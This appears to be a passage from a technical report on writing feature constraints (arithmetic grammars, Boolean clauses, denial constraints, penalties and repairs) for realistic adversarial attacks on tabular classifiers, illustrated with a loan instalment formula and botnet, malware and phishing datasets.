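The malware data describe Windows programs by the code libraries and functions they import, the sections of the file, and statistics such as the share of the file taken up by each possible byte value. There are only seven relations, but each involves most of the 24,222 features. A single rule can link many features because of how they are defined. A byte has 256 possible values, so the 256 shares must add up to 1. This is a linear equation, and an attack that raises one share has to lower others by the same total amount.

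The table doesn't support using non-linearity as a measure of how hard rules are to satisfy. RLN failed completely under attack on the loan data, where seven of the ten relations are non-linear, but was barely affected on the botnet data, where all 360 are linear. Given the malware result, the number of rules is no better a measure. The datasets also differ in their models and fixed features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

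When Simonetto and colleagues ran only the gradient-based part of the attack on five models trained on the botnet data, it did not fool any of them on any additional rows. The full attack adds a genetic search, which keeps a population of changed rows and recombines the best. In the benchmark, this search reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8% and TabNet's from 96.0% to zero. Valid rows that fooled these models therefore existed within the budget, and the gradient method missed them even though every rule was linear. With 360 rules, a step that helps to fool the model probably breaks several of them at once. The loan formula is easier to satisfy because the software can recalculate the instalment.

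Leaving the rules out of an attack can also hide a model's weaknesses on the phishing data, as it did for the loans. TabTransformer kept 82.5% accuracy against an attack that ignored the rules and 8.9% against one that applied them.

### The instalment formula

With I, L, R and T for the instalment, the amount, the monthly rate and the number of months, the repayment formula from earlier is

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

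For 10,000 dollars at 1% a month, the calculation runs as follows for the two terms on offer.

| Step | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + R)^T | 1.43077 | 1.81670 |
| R(1 + R)^T | 0.0143077 | 0.0181670 |
| (1 + R)^T − 1 | 0.43077 | 0.81670 |
| Second line divided by third | 0.0332143 | 0.0222444 |
| Multiplied by 10,000 | 332.14 dollars | 222.44 dollars |

The fourth line is the instalment for each dollar borrowed, which is constant once the rate and the term are fixed. At a rate of 1%, the formula becomes I = 0.0332143 · L over 36 months, or I = 0.0222444 · L over 60. On a graph of instalment against amount, the valid loans at this rate lie on two straight lines that start at zero. The borrower can move along either line by changing the amount and the instalment together, or switch lines by changing the term.

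Now suppose that a tester makes the mistake of marking the instalment as immutable as well as the rate. On the graph, this adds a horizontal line at 332.14 dollars, which crosses each of the two sloping lines once. It meets the 36-month line at 10,000 dollars, the original loan. It meets the 60-month line at

332.14 / 0.0222444 ≈ 14,931 dollars.

An attacker who could choose any amount from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars now has only two amounts left, one for each loan term. If the lender accepts only whole dollars and rounds the instalment to the cent, the original row is the only valid one. Over 60 months, 14,931 dollars costs 332.13 a month and 14,932 dollars costs 332.15, so no whole-dollar amount gives 332.14.

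The mistake is hard to spot because the original loan still satisfies every rule, so a check on genuine data finds no violations. Counting the degrees of freedom beforehand helps to catch it. The amount, rate and instalment are three continuous columns. The equation removes one degree of freedom and each of the two fixed columns removes another, which leaves 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. A tester who gets zero should ask whether the real borrower would also be unable to change any of these values.

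### A formula the grammar can't quite hold

The repayment formula is difficult to write in this grammar because the grammar has no power operator. When the exponent is a known number, repeated multiplication can replace the power, so (1 + R)^36 becomes 36 copies of (1 + R) multiplied together. But the exponent here is the feature T, and the grammar has no way to repeat a multiplication T times.

The solution is one case for each term. With P₃₆ and P₆₀ as shorthand for the two written-out products, the rule is

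(T = 36 ∧ I = L · R · P₃₆ / (P₃₆ − 1)) ∨ (T = 60 ∧ I = L · R · P₆₀ / (P₆₀ − 1)).

This is long but manageable for two terms, and it needs no separate rule for the permitted terms. It would have 79 cases for a lender that offers every whole number of months from 6 to 84.

Written-out cases also have to stay consistent with the other rules. Suppose the lender introduces a 48-month loan, and someone adds 48 to the list of permitted terms but forgets to update the instalment rule. Neither case in that rule covers a 48-month loan, so the checker rejects all such loans, including a correct one of 10,000 dollars at 263.34 a month.

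The software is more flexible than the printed grammar. The documentation of TabularBench gives +, −, * and / as examples of its arithmetic operators and lets users define others, so a tester can add a power operator and write the formula once. It also lists a logarithm, which the grammar lacks and which happens to be enough. Rearranging the repayment formula gives (1 + R)^T = I / (I − L·R), and taking logarithms of both sides turns this into

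T = (log I − log(I − L·R)) / log(1 + R).

The formula now works for any loan term without raising anything to a power. For the original loan, L·R is the first month's interest of 100 dollars, and the right side comes to 36. However, errors are now measured in months, so any tolerance must be in months too. If an attack changes the instalment to 330 dollars, the right side becomes 36.28, so an error of 2.14 dollars appears as 0.28 of a month. This version also calculates the term from the instalment, while software that recalculates the instalment after each step needs the reverse.

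### Division by zero

The formula fails when the interest rate is zero, because (1 + R)^T − 1 and R(1 + R)^T are then both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The feature table for this lender requires a rate above 0%, so no valid loan causes the error. A lender that offers interest-free loans would need a separate case, (R = 0 ∧ I = L / T), where the instalment is the amount divided by the number of months (277.78 dollars in this example).

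A separate case makes the rule logically correct, but the program may still divide by zero. Simonetto and colleagues measure how far a row is from satisfying an "or" by computing a penalty for each side and taking the smaller one, so the software evaluates the division even for a loan to which it doesn't apply.

TabularBench's SafeDivision operator returns a fallback value chosen by the user when the denominator is zero. This value has to match what the data pipeline stores in such cases. For example, the share of open accounts has a zero denominator for a first-time borrower with no accounts. If the lender's software stores 0 for that share but the rule falls back to −1, the checker will reject every such borrower.

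Multiplying out also avoids the division, as with the packet rule, but it loosens an equation slightly. If a borrower has no accounts, share · total = open holds for any share, because both sides are 0. An attack could then set that borrower's share to 0.9 without violating the rule.

### Writing the rules in Python

In TabularBench, a rule looks much like the formula. The documentation starts with an example in which the first column must equal the sum of the next two (Python counts columns from zero):

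```
Feature(0) == Feature(1) + Feature(2)
```

Here, Python turns a comparison like this into an object that stores the comparison and its parts, much like the table of pieces above, instead of immediately returning true or false as it normally would. The software can then evaluate the object on any row or convert it into a penalty for an attack.

Columns can also go by name, which is safer, because a rule that refers to column 14 silently changes its meaning when someone inserts a new column 3. The rule on open accounts is

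```
Feature("open_acc") <= Feature("total_acc")
```

The vertical bar means "or". The Lending Club rules limit the term to 36 or 60 months, and the documentation shows how to replace that rule with one that also allows 48:

```
(Feature("term") == Constant(36)) | (Feature("term") == Constant(48)) | (Feature("term") == Constant(60))
```

In the same style, with made-up column names, the phishing rule about slashes would be

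```
(Feature("http") <= Constant(0)) | (Constant(1) <= Feature("slashes"))
```

The brackets are needed because Python applies the vertical bar before comparisons and would otherwise group the pieces wrongly. Chained comparisons such as `Constant(0) <= Feature("open_acc") <= Feature("total_acc")` can also cause errors. Python joins the two halves with its own "and", which for ordinary objects keeps only the second, so the lower bound would be lost without an error message. Writing the two comparisons as separate rules avoids this.

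An equation can be written with ==, which requires exact equality, or with the longer form EqualConstraint, which accepts a tolerance. For the original loan, the formula gives 332.1431 dollars but the lender recorded 332.14, so an exact rule would reject a valid row.

### What the language leaves out

Some missing operations are only an inconvenience. The grammar has no "maximum", for instance, but a writer can build one. The botnet data include the largest number of bytes in any connection. If the attacker adds exactly one connection, its size is the increase in total bytes, and the new maximum m is the larger of the old maximum and that increase:

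(m ≥ x_m) ∧ (m ≥ bytes − x_bytes) ∧ (m = x_m ∨ m = bytes − x_bytes).

The two inequalities ensure that m is at least as large as both numbers, and the "or" ensures that it equals one of them.

The language also cannot express rules that depend on several rows of the dataset, because a formula can refer only to one row and its original version. A lender may require that no two loans share an identification number, or that one person's loans add up to at most 40,000 dollars. Two loans of 25,000 dollars to the same borrower each pass every rule in this section, but together they exceed that limit.

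One remedy is to add the missing information to the row. A column for "amount already owed to this lender" turns the 40,000-dollar limit into an ordinary inequality. Each row of the botnet data similarly summarises many connections. Without such a column, a tester needs a notation that can refer to two rows at once. Ben-Tov and colleagues use one such notation, denial constraints from database research, to define relations between samples as well as between features.

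## Boolean clauses and denial constraints as alternative notations

Researchers also write relations between features as Boolean clauses, which come from formal logic, and as denial constraints, which come from databases. Their main advantage over the arithmetic grammar is that algorithms can extract ("mine") them from a dataset, so nobody has to write them by hand. However, they can't express most of the arithmetic that the grammar can.

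### Boolean clauses

A literal is a statement about a row that is either true or false, such as "term = 60". A clause joins literals with "or". A rule set is in conjunctive normal form (CNF) if it consists of clauses joined by "and":

(literal₁ ∨ literal₂) ∧ (literal₃ ∨ literal₄ ∨ literal₅) ∧ …

A row passes if every clause contains at least one true literal. The lender's limit on short loans, (amount ≤ 30,000) ∨ (term = 60), is already a clause.

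Any formula built from "and" and "or" has an equivalent in CNF, but a careless conversion can be enormous. The instalment rule had one case for each term, (T = 36 ∧ I = I₃₆) ∨ (T = 60 ∧ I = I₆₀), where I₃₆ and I₆₀ stand for the formula at each term. Multiplying this out gives four clauses, and the number doubles with every further term. A lender with 79 terms would need about 6 × 10²³. It is better to turn each case into an if-then rule first:

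(T = 36 ∨ T = 60) ∧ (T ≠ 36 ∨ I = I₃₆) ∧ (T ≠ 60 ∨ I = I₆₀).

This version needs only 80 clauses for 79 terms.

As the example shows, CNF allows arithmetic, because a literal can contain a whole formula. The limits come from which literals a particular tool accepts. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) allows only literals of the form "this feature has one of these values".

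One of their examples concerns TCP and UDP, two protocols for carrying network traffic. In a simplified network, remote login (SSH) works only over TCP, clock synchronisation (NTP) only over UDP, and name lookup (DNS) over either. Two clauses state this:

(protocol ∈ {TCP} ∨ service ∈ {DNS, NTP}) ∧ (protocol ∈ {UDP} ∨ service ∈ {SSH, DNS}).

SSH over UDP breaks the left clause, and NTP over TCP breaks the right one.

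### Reading clauses mined from data

Sheatsley and colleagues mine clauses with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible clause and deletes each one that some row in the data breaks. Suppose there are two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂, and the data contain only the rows (no, no) and (yes, yes). Of the four possible clauses, the row (no, no) removes x₁ ∨ x₂, and (yes, yes) removes ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. The remaining two, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), require the features to be equal.

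A surviving clause means only that no row in the data broke it, so it may be a real rule or just a common pattern. In NSL-KDD, an old dataset of network connections, the algorithm learned that a rejected connection carries zero bytes, which follows from how the dataset counts bytes. It also learned that connections to a certain service that failed during setup were spread over many destinations. Sheatsley and colleagues found that almost all of this traffic came from attackers probing a network. But a computer can also fail repeatedly at a single destination, so a tester who treats this clause as a hard rule will reject possible traffic.

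The number of values allowed in each literal determines how strict the mined rules are. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two columns of four values each, where the data contain four of the 16 possible combinations. With one value per literal, the mined clauses accept seven combinations. With two values they accept five, and with three they accept only the four in the data, so the rules just reproduce the dataset.

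The experiments use one value per literal, which leaves the attacker the most freedom. This setting can miss real rules, including the one about protocols. There are six possible clauses for protocol and service, and each fails for at least one of the four genuine combinations. For example, "TCP or DNS" fails for NTP over UDP.

The experiments still produced 5,330 clauses from 11 network features and 1,995 from 10 phishing-page features. These counts are inflated because every mined clause includes a literal for every feature, so a short rule about two features appears as many long clauses, one for each combination of the other features' values. A person could hardly review such a list line by line.

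### What numbers lose when they become bins

A numeric feature has too many values for this method, so the software first divides its range into bins and treats each bin as a category. Sheatsley and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that sets the number of bins automatically. In a later variant, Ben-Tov and colleagues used four bins per feature for the bank marketing and income datasets and six for the phishing dataset.

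Suppose the bins for both account counts are 0–9, 10–19 and so on. The rule "open ≤ total" then becomes a list of forbidden pairs of bins, including

(open ∉ 10–19) ∨ (total ∉ 0–9).

This rejects a borrower with 12 open accounts out of 7 total. A borrower with 8 open accounts out of 5 total passes, because both numbers fall in the bin 0–9, as they do for many genuine borrowers.

Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that clauses miss any dependency inside a bin, which matters most for small changes. With four bins, each covers a quarter of the feature's range on average, but their attack moves a numeric feature by at most a thirtieth of that range. Many of its changes therefore stay within one bin, where the clauses can't detect them.

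### Denial constraints

A denial constraint lists conditions that can never all hold together. In its usual form it applies to every pair of rows, t and t′:

for all t, t′: ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₖ).

Each condition p, called a predicate, compares a value in one row with a value in the other using =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥. *EviDC* (2026), a paper on mining these rules, specifies that categories can be compared only with = and ≠.

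Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, give an example about tax. Within one state, a person with a higher income should pay more:

¬(state = state′ ∧ income > income′ ∧ tax ≤ tax′).

In their table of 15 people, Julia and Jimmy both live in Washington. Julia earns $27,000 and pays $1,400 in tax, while Jimmy earns $24,000 and pays $1,600. Each row is plausible by itself, but together they break the rule.

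According to *Rapidash* (2023), the same form covers several rules that databases otherwise treat separately. It can require identification numbers to be unique, with ¬(id = id′) for any two different loans. It can also require some columns to determine another. For example, ¬(zip = zip′ ∧ state ≠ state′) prevents one postcode from lying in two states.

Some versions also allow predicates that compare a column with a constant or with another column of the same row, as in ¬(open > total). A denial constraint on a single row is a clause written as a negated conjunction. For example, ¬(amount > 30,000 ∧ term = 36) is the lender's limit in this form.

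Mining algorithms often tolerate exceptions, so that one bad record doesn't eliminate a useful rule. Readers need to know whether the tolerance is a share of pairs or of rows. In the table of 15 people, 2 of the 210 ordered pairs (0.95%) break the tax rule, but removing every violation means deleting 2 of the 15 people (13.3%). Ben-Tov and colleagues set a tolerance of 1%, but describe it in one place as a share of pairs and in another as a share of rows. The tax rule would fall within a 1% limit on pairs but far outside a 1% limit on rows.

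### Checking one changed row against the training data

An attack produces one row, but a pair rule needs two. Ben-Tov and colleagues put the changed row in the place of t and a training row in the place of t′. The values of the training row are known, so they become constants. With Jimmy as the training row, the tax rule turns into

¬(state = Washington ∧ income > 24,000 ∧ tax ≤ 1,600).

This single-row rule requires anyone in Washington who earns more than 24,000 dollars to pay more than 1,600 in tax.

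Each of the other training rows supplies different constants and so gives another rule. With |D| denial constraints and |X_train| training rows, a complete check of one changed row takes |D|·|X_train| comparisons. The bank marketing data have about 39,000 training rows, so 5,000 constraints would require almost 200 million comparisons.

To avoid this, Ben-Tov and colleagues kept only one training row per constraint in their main experiments, which left 5,000 checks. Keeping fewer rows weakens the rules. If Jimmy's row is the only one kept, the tax rule no longer checks anyone outside Washington or anyone who earns 24,000 dollars or less. They also chose the training rows that conflicted least with other rows, which may favour rows that rule out little.

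The changed row's position in the rule also matters. Someone in Washington who earns 20,000 dollars and pays 1,700 is inconsistent with Jimmy, who earns more and pays less, but the rule above accepts that person because the income is below 24,000. To catch the error, a checker has to try the changed row in both positions or include a mirrored rule with < and ≥.

### When a column can only be compared with itself

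Ben-Tov and colleagues mined constraints with FastADC, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of possible predicates. To limit that number, they compared each column only with the same column in the other row. For example, income could be compared with income′ but not with tax′, and open could not be compared with total. They argue that comparisons between different columns are mostly irrelevant because the columns mean different things.

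That is reasonable for age and account balance, but it excludes "open ≤ total" and "the host name is no longer than the web address". Their own test rules for phishing pages show how much is lost. They wrote five by hand, and four of them compare or add different columns:

- An address has fewer digits than characters.
- Twice the number of sensitive words is less than the number of characters.
- Two shares of links add up to at most 1.
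- If a third link feature equals 1, those two shares add up to less than 0.3.

None of the four rules can be written exactly if each column is compared only with itself. Comparing different columns would be enough for the rule about digits, but the other three also need multiplication or addition. Constants from training rows can approximate some of these rules. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build the altered phishing pages, they found that the mined constraints captured the limit on digits but missed the finer dependencies between link shares.

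### One rule in three notations

The bank marketing data include "previous", the number of earlier contacts with a client, and "poutcome", the outcome of the earlier campaign, which is −1 if unknown. Each notation can express the rule that a client with no earlier contacts must have an unknown outcome.

| Notation | No previous contact implies previous outcome unknown |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic grammar | (previous ≥ 1) ∨ (poutcome = −1) |
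| Boolean clause | previous ∈ {1, 2, 3, …} ∨ poutcome ∈ {−1} |
| Denial constraint | ¬(previous = 0 ∧ poutcome ≠ −1) |

The three lines are equivalent, but mining may not find the last two. The clause has a literal with many values, which the one-value setting forbids unless "previous" has only two bins.

The denial constraint needs constants, and pair rules that compare each column with itself across two rows have none. One client's number of contacts can be smaller than, equal to or larger than another's, and their outcomes can be the same or different. All six combinations occur among clients the bank had contacted before, so every such pair rule on these two columns has exceptions.

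A suitable training row can solve this. The pair rule

¬(previous = previous′ ∧ poutcome ≠ poutcome′)

is false in general, because two clients with three contacts each may have had different outcomes. But if the training row is a client with no previous contact, the constants are 0 and −1, and the result is exactly the rule in the table. The algorithm will find the pair rule in the first place only if its exceptions are rare enough to stay within the tolerance.

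### The instalment equation

The arithmetic grammar can state the instalment equation, with one case for each term. Clauses that only list values can't calculate anything, so they would need a lookup table with entries such as

(amount ≠ 10,000) ∨ (term ≠ 36) ∨ (instalment = 332.14).

For whole-dollar loans from 1,000 to 40,000 dollars and two terms, that makes 78,002 clauses for an interest rate of 1% alone. Grouping amounts into bins reduces the number of clauses, but they no longer enforce the equation exactly. If one bin covers amounts from 9,000 to 11,000 dollars, genuine 36-month instalments at this rate range from 298.93 to 365.36 dollars, so the altered instalment of 330 dollars passes.

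Denial constraints can state two consequences of the equation. Loans with the same amount, rate and term have the same instalment, and at a given rate and term a larger loan costs more each month:

¬(L = L′ ∧ R = R′ ∧ T = T′ ∧ I ≠ I′)

¬(R = R′ ∧ T = T′ ∧ L > L′ ∧ I ≤ I′)

Neither rule determines the correct instalment, so if the lender overcharged every borrower by 10 dollars a month, all its loans would still satisfy both rules.

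How precisely these rules check an instalment depends on the training rows. Suppose the nearest training loans at the same rate and term are 9,900 dollars with an instalment of 328.82 and 10,100 dollars with an instalment of 335.46. With the mirrored rule included, the instalment for 10,000 dollars can be anything between those two values, so an incorrect instalment of 330 passes. A training loan of 9,950 dollars with an instalment of 330.48 would expose the error, because the larger loan would have the smaller instalment. If no training loan has the same rate and term, neither rule checks the instalment.

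Livshits and colleagues mention an extension that compares one column with a constant multiple of another, but they warn that such extensions would slow mining considerably. At 1% over 36 months, the instalment is 0.0332143 times the amount, so a predicate of this kind could express the equation (apart from rounding) for that one combination of rate and term.

### Correlations, feature groups and constraint layers

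Some attack tools use a matrix of correlations instead of rules. The Pearson correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. According to Simonetto and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) uses it, among other measures, to build a matrix that restricts the direction and size of each change. For the loan, such a matrix would make the amount and the instalment rise together. But an attack could still produce an impossible loan by raising the amount by 1,000 dollars and the instalment by 10, when the correct increase is 33.21.

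*Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes an attack that preserves correlations across the dataset. One version uses distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships and makes successful changes harder to find. But because a correlation describes many rows at once, a dataset can keep all its correlations while individual rows break the instalment formula.

Chernikova and Oprea define feature groups with procedures rather than formulas. A programmer writes an update function for each group from building blocks. These include ratios within an interval, weighted sums with a fixed total, a feature equal to one column divided by another, and the order minimum ≤ average ≤ maximum. If the result exceeds the perturbation budget, the software halves the change and tries again.

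The instalment equation suits this approach well, with the amount as the feature that changes first. But the domain knowledge is written into code for one application, and Simonetto and colleagues found the published botnet version too specialised to reuse in other domains. An update function also produces valid rows but doesn't directly check rows from other sources, although a checker can rerun the calculation and compare the results.

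Another option comes from research on synthetic tables, where *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) adds a layer that forces a generative model's output to satisfy linear inequalities. The layer goes through the features one at a time and changes a value as little as possible when it conflicts with those already settled. For example, if the model produces 22 open accounts out of a total of 20, the layer lowers the open accounts to 20 if it settles the total first, or raises the total to 22 if it settles the open accounts first.

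*Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) extends the layer to linear inequalities joined by "or". *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives an example in which, if two features add up to more than 10, the difference between two others must be below 5. As a clause, this is (a + b ≤ 10) ∨ (c − d < 5). Linear inequalities can express "open ≤ total" exactly, without bins, but they still cannot express the full instalment equation because it multiplies features together.

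### Which notation to choose

The arithmetic grammar is usually the best choice for rules that someone already knows, and it is the only one of the three main notations that can state the instalment equation in full. Clauses suit mostly categorical data, especially if the tester plans to use a logic solver, since many solvers take CNF as input. Denial constraints are the natural choice for rules across rows, and they are also useful when there is plenty of data but no expert to write the rules. Attacks that rely on them are still used, for example in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which uses the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues for its tests on tables.

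A tester can also combine them. Once a training row has supplied the constants, a denial constraint translates directly into the grammar. The tax rule with Jimmy's values becomes

(state ≠ Washington) ∨ (income ≤ 24,000) ∨ (tax > 1,600).

A practitioner can therefore mine candidates as denial constraints, have a domain expert discard those that hold only by chance, and store the rest with the handwritten formulas.

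| Notation | Arithmetic | If-then rules | Rules across rows | Readability | Mining from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic grammar | +, −, × and ÷ | Yes, through "or" | Only between a changed row and its original | Good for anyone used to formulas | No standard method; people write the rules |
| Clauses that list values | None | Yes | No | Good for one clause, poor for thousands | Yes, but numbers need bins |
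| Denial constraints | Comparisons only | Yes, in "never both" form | Yes | Good if short, though the negation takes practice | Yes, and some algorithms tolerate exceptions |
| Correlation matrix | Overall trends only | No | No; it summarises the whole dataset | Easy to read, but easy to mistake for a rule | Yes, by direct calculation |
| Feature groups | Anything a programmer can code | Yes, in code | Only if the code has access to other rows | Requires reading the code | No |
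| Linear-constraint layers | Sums of features times constants | Yes, in the 2025 version | No | Good | No; the layer needs the rules as input |

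## Turning rules into penalties, repairs and solver queries

A rule such as "open ≤ total" is either true or false for a given row. That is enough to check a finished row, but an attack also has to correct invalid rows, and knowing that a rule is broken doesn't show how to fix the row. Software can therefore turn the rule into a penalty, a repair or a solver query. A penalty measures how far the row is from satisfying the rule. A repair overwrites a value so that the rule holds again. A solver query goes to a general-purpose program that searches for values satisfying all the rules at once.

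### From formula to penalty

A penalty function is zero when a rule holds and positive when it doesn't. The 2021 framework by Simonetto and colleagues includes a table that gives the penalty for each form of rule. Below, p₁ and p₂ are the penalties for rules ω₁ and ω₂, "abs" gives a number without its sign, and τ (tau) is a tiny positive number such as 0.000001. The examples are new to this report.

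| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | p₁ + p₂ | One part is off by 2 and the other by 1: 3 |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | min(p₁, p₂) | One part is off by 2 and the other by 1: 1 |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) | 22 open accounts out of 20: 2 |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) | 30 digits in a 30-character address, where digits < characters: τ |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | abs(ψ₁ − ψ₂) | An instalment 5 dollars too high: 5 |
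| ψ ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | Smallest abs(ψ − ψᵢ) | A term of 50 months, where 36 and 60 are allowed: 10 |

Rules with ≥ or > need no separate lines, because swapping the two sides turns them into ≤ or <. "And" adds the penalties because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. "Or" takes the smaller penalty because satisfying either side is enough. A program computes the penalty of a long rule from the inside out, as it does when checking whether the rule is true, then adds up the penalties of all the rules in Ω.

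Suppose an attack lowers the loan from 10,000 to 9,500 dollars and leaves the instalment at 332.14. The repayment formula gives 9,500 × 0.0332143 = 315.54, so the penalty is 332.14 − 315.54 = 16.60 dollars (16.61 if neither instalment is rounded). The original loan also has a penalty of about 0.003 because the lender rounded the instalment to the cent. Equations therefore need a tolerance.

### When a broken rule costs almost nothing

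The penalty for < can be almost zero even when a row breaks the rule. For example, one phishing rule requires an address containing "http" to also contain a slash. It is written (a ≤ 0) ∨ (b > 0), where a counts occurrences of "http" and b counts slashes. For a row with one "http" and no slash, the left side has a penalty of 1. The right side is rewritten as 0 < b, and its penalty is max(0, 0 − 0 + τ) = τ. "Or" takes the smaller penalty, so this impossible address gets a penalty of only τ, or 0.000001.

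If the writer uses b ≥ 1 instead, the right side is also off by 1, and the row scores 1, a million times as much.

| "http" (a) | Slashes (b) | Penalty with b > 0 | Penalty with b ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | τ | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | τ | 1 |

With a low score, any tolerance larger than τ accepts the row. The score also adds very little to the objective of an attack that weighs penalties against the model's error, so the attack may leave the violation in place. If it does raise b, it can stop at 0.000001, which rounds back to zero slashes.

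The substitute for ≠ suggested earlier, (a < b) ∨ (a > b), has the same problem. When a and b are equal, its penalty is only τ, because the smallest change would make them unequal. The lender's rule against large short loans, for example, is (amount ≤ 30,000) ∨ (term ≠ 36). A loan of 35,000 dollars over 36 months has a penalty of 5,000 on the left and τ on the right, so the rule's penalty is the smaller of the two, τ. With "term = 60" in place of "term ≠ 36", the penalty is min(5,000, 24) = 24.

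### Units decide which rule dominates

That 24 is in months, and it was chosen over an amount in dollars because it is the smaller number. The table compares and adds penalties without regard to their units. The altered loan from the start, which breaks one rule from each family, shows the effect. The last column divides each penalty by the range assumed earlier for that feature (2 percentage points for the rate, 1,500 dollars for the instalment and 90 for open accounts).

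| Broken rule | Penalty as stored | Penalty divided by range |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays at 1% (it is now 0.9%) | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| The instalment follows the formula (330.00 instead of 326.44) | 3.56 | 0.002 |
| Open accounts are at least 0 (now −1) | 1 | 0.011 |
| Home-ownership columns are 0 or 1 (now 0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| Sum | 4.761 | 0.263 |

With the values as stored, the instalment makes up three quarters of the summed penalty. The rate hardly counts, but only because the software stores 1% as 0.01. After rescaling, home ownership makes up three quarters and the instalment less than 1%. Storing the instalment in cents would raise its penalty to 356 and make the other penalties negligible.

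Rescaling keeps an arbitrary choice of unit from determining how much each error counts, but it doesn't make the errors equally serious. An instalment that is wrong by 15 dollars now scores only 0.01. Simonetto and colleagues assume features scaled to between 0 and 1, but the repayment formula holds only in the original units, so the software has to convert the values back before it evaluates the rule. It can then divide the error by the size of error the tester considers serious, perhaps one dollar for the instalment and one account for the counts.

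### Following penalties downhill

The gradient attack in the 2021 framework, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the model's error and looks for the change δ that makes the difference as large as possible:

error(x + δ) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ωᵢ).

The attack follows slopes, so each step depends more on how fast a penalty changes as a feature moves than on the penalty's current size. The instalment penalty falls by one dollar for each dollar the instalment moves toward its correct value, whether the error is 16 dollars or 16 cents.

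This steady pull makes equations hard to satisfy exactly. Suppose the attack holds the amount at 9,500 dollars and moves the instalment in steps of 5 dollars. The error shrinks from 16.60 to 11.60, 6.60 and 1.60 dollars. The next step overshoots by 3.40, and the attack then alternates between these last two positions. Smaller steps reduce the swing but rarely bring the error to exactly zero.

Constraints containing "or" cause a different problem. The penalty for "term = 36 or term = 60" is zero at both values and peaks at 48 months, so it pushes a row at 47 months back towards 36 even if only a 60-month loan would fool the model. C-PGD therefore includes only convex penalties, which have no such peak, in its gradient and leaves the others to a repair function.

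On the loans, C-PGD found rows that satisfied the rules for 61.68% of the originals, though far fewer of those rows also fooled the network. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, it found no rows that satisfied them all, even when the number of steps was doubled to 2,000. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to summing the penalties, because each rule adds its own gradient and many of these gradients point in different or opposite directions. For example, if the recorded minimum, average and maximum are 500, 400 and 300 bytes, "minimum ≤ average" pushes the average up and "average ≤ maximum" pushes it down, so the two gradients on the average cancel.

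The framework's genetic search, MoEvA2, uses the same table but needs no slopes. It treats the total penalty as a score to minimise alongside the model's confidence and the distance. It found valid rows that fooled the network for all 389 botnet examples, so the penalties themselves were not the problem. The search needed many generations, with a success rate of 12.92% after 100 and 99.48% after 500.

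A tester who must use gradients can give each rule its own weight and raise the weight of any rule that stays broken. This is a standard technique in constrained optimisation, and it helps when the penalty for one rule is too small to influence the attack. However, it doesn't give the attack a way to satisfy an equation exactly.

### Repairs

When a rule is an equation, it is simpler to calculate the answer. Simonetto and colleagues do this in CAPGD, their 2024 gradient attack. They look for rules of the form f = ψ, where f is a single feature, and overwrite f with the value of ψ. After the attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars, the repair sets the instalment to 315.54, and the penalty drops from 16.60 to zero, apart from rounding.

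TabularBench provides this as a function. For the rule that the first column equals the sum of the other two, its documentation gives these rows.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 9, 4, 5 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 15, 7, 8 |

The writer has to choose which feature to overwrite, because the rule alone doesn't determine it. The first row would also satisfy the rule as (0, −2, 2), but if the middle column is a count, it can't be negative. For the loan, recalculating the amount from the instalment of 332.14 dollars a month would return it to about 10,000 and erase the attacker's change. The feature to overwrite is normally the one that the real system computes from the others.

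CAPGD runs the repair after every step. Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAPGD without these repairs, which shows how much they contribute. The table gives the percentage of loans from the attacked class that each model still classified correctly. A changed row counts against the model only if it is valid.

| Model | Before the attack | Attack without repair at each step | Attack with repair at each step |
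|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 38.3 | 27.1 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| STG | 66.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 30.4 | 6.3 |

On the phishing, intensive-care and botnet data, the repair changed these accuracies by at most 0.2 percentage points. This fits the phishing rules, which are mainly inequalities and if-then statements and so leave little for an "f = ψ" repair to overwrite.

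Repairing an inequality also requires choosing which feature to change. The constraint layer described earlier for synthetic tables chooses according to its feature order, and a blog post, *2b. Constrained Adversarial DGMs (C-AdvDGMs)*, describes using such a layer to generate adversarial examples. According to a companion post, *2. Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models*, repairing rows after generation guarantees that they satisfy the rules, which constraint-aware optimisation alone may not. However, the repair may undo the attack. For example, correcting an impossible account count may let the model classify the row correctly again.

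### Order and cycles

Repairs can depend on each other. Suppose the loan table also has a column for the instalment as a share of monthly income, and the borrower earns 4,000 dollars a month. The attack lowers the loan amount to 9,500 dollars.

- If the software repairs the share first, it uses the old instalment and gets 332.14 / 4,000 = 0.0830. It then corrects the instalment to 315.54, and the share is out of date.
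- If it repairs the instalment first, the share comes out as 315.54 / 4,000 = 0.0789, and both rules hold.

The general method is to draw an arrow from each feature to every feature computed from it, and to repair a feature only after repairing all the features that point to it. Such an order exists whenever the arrows don't form a loop.
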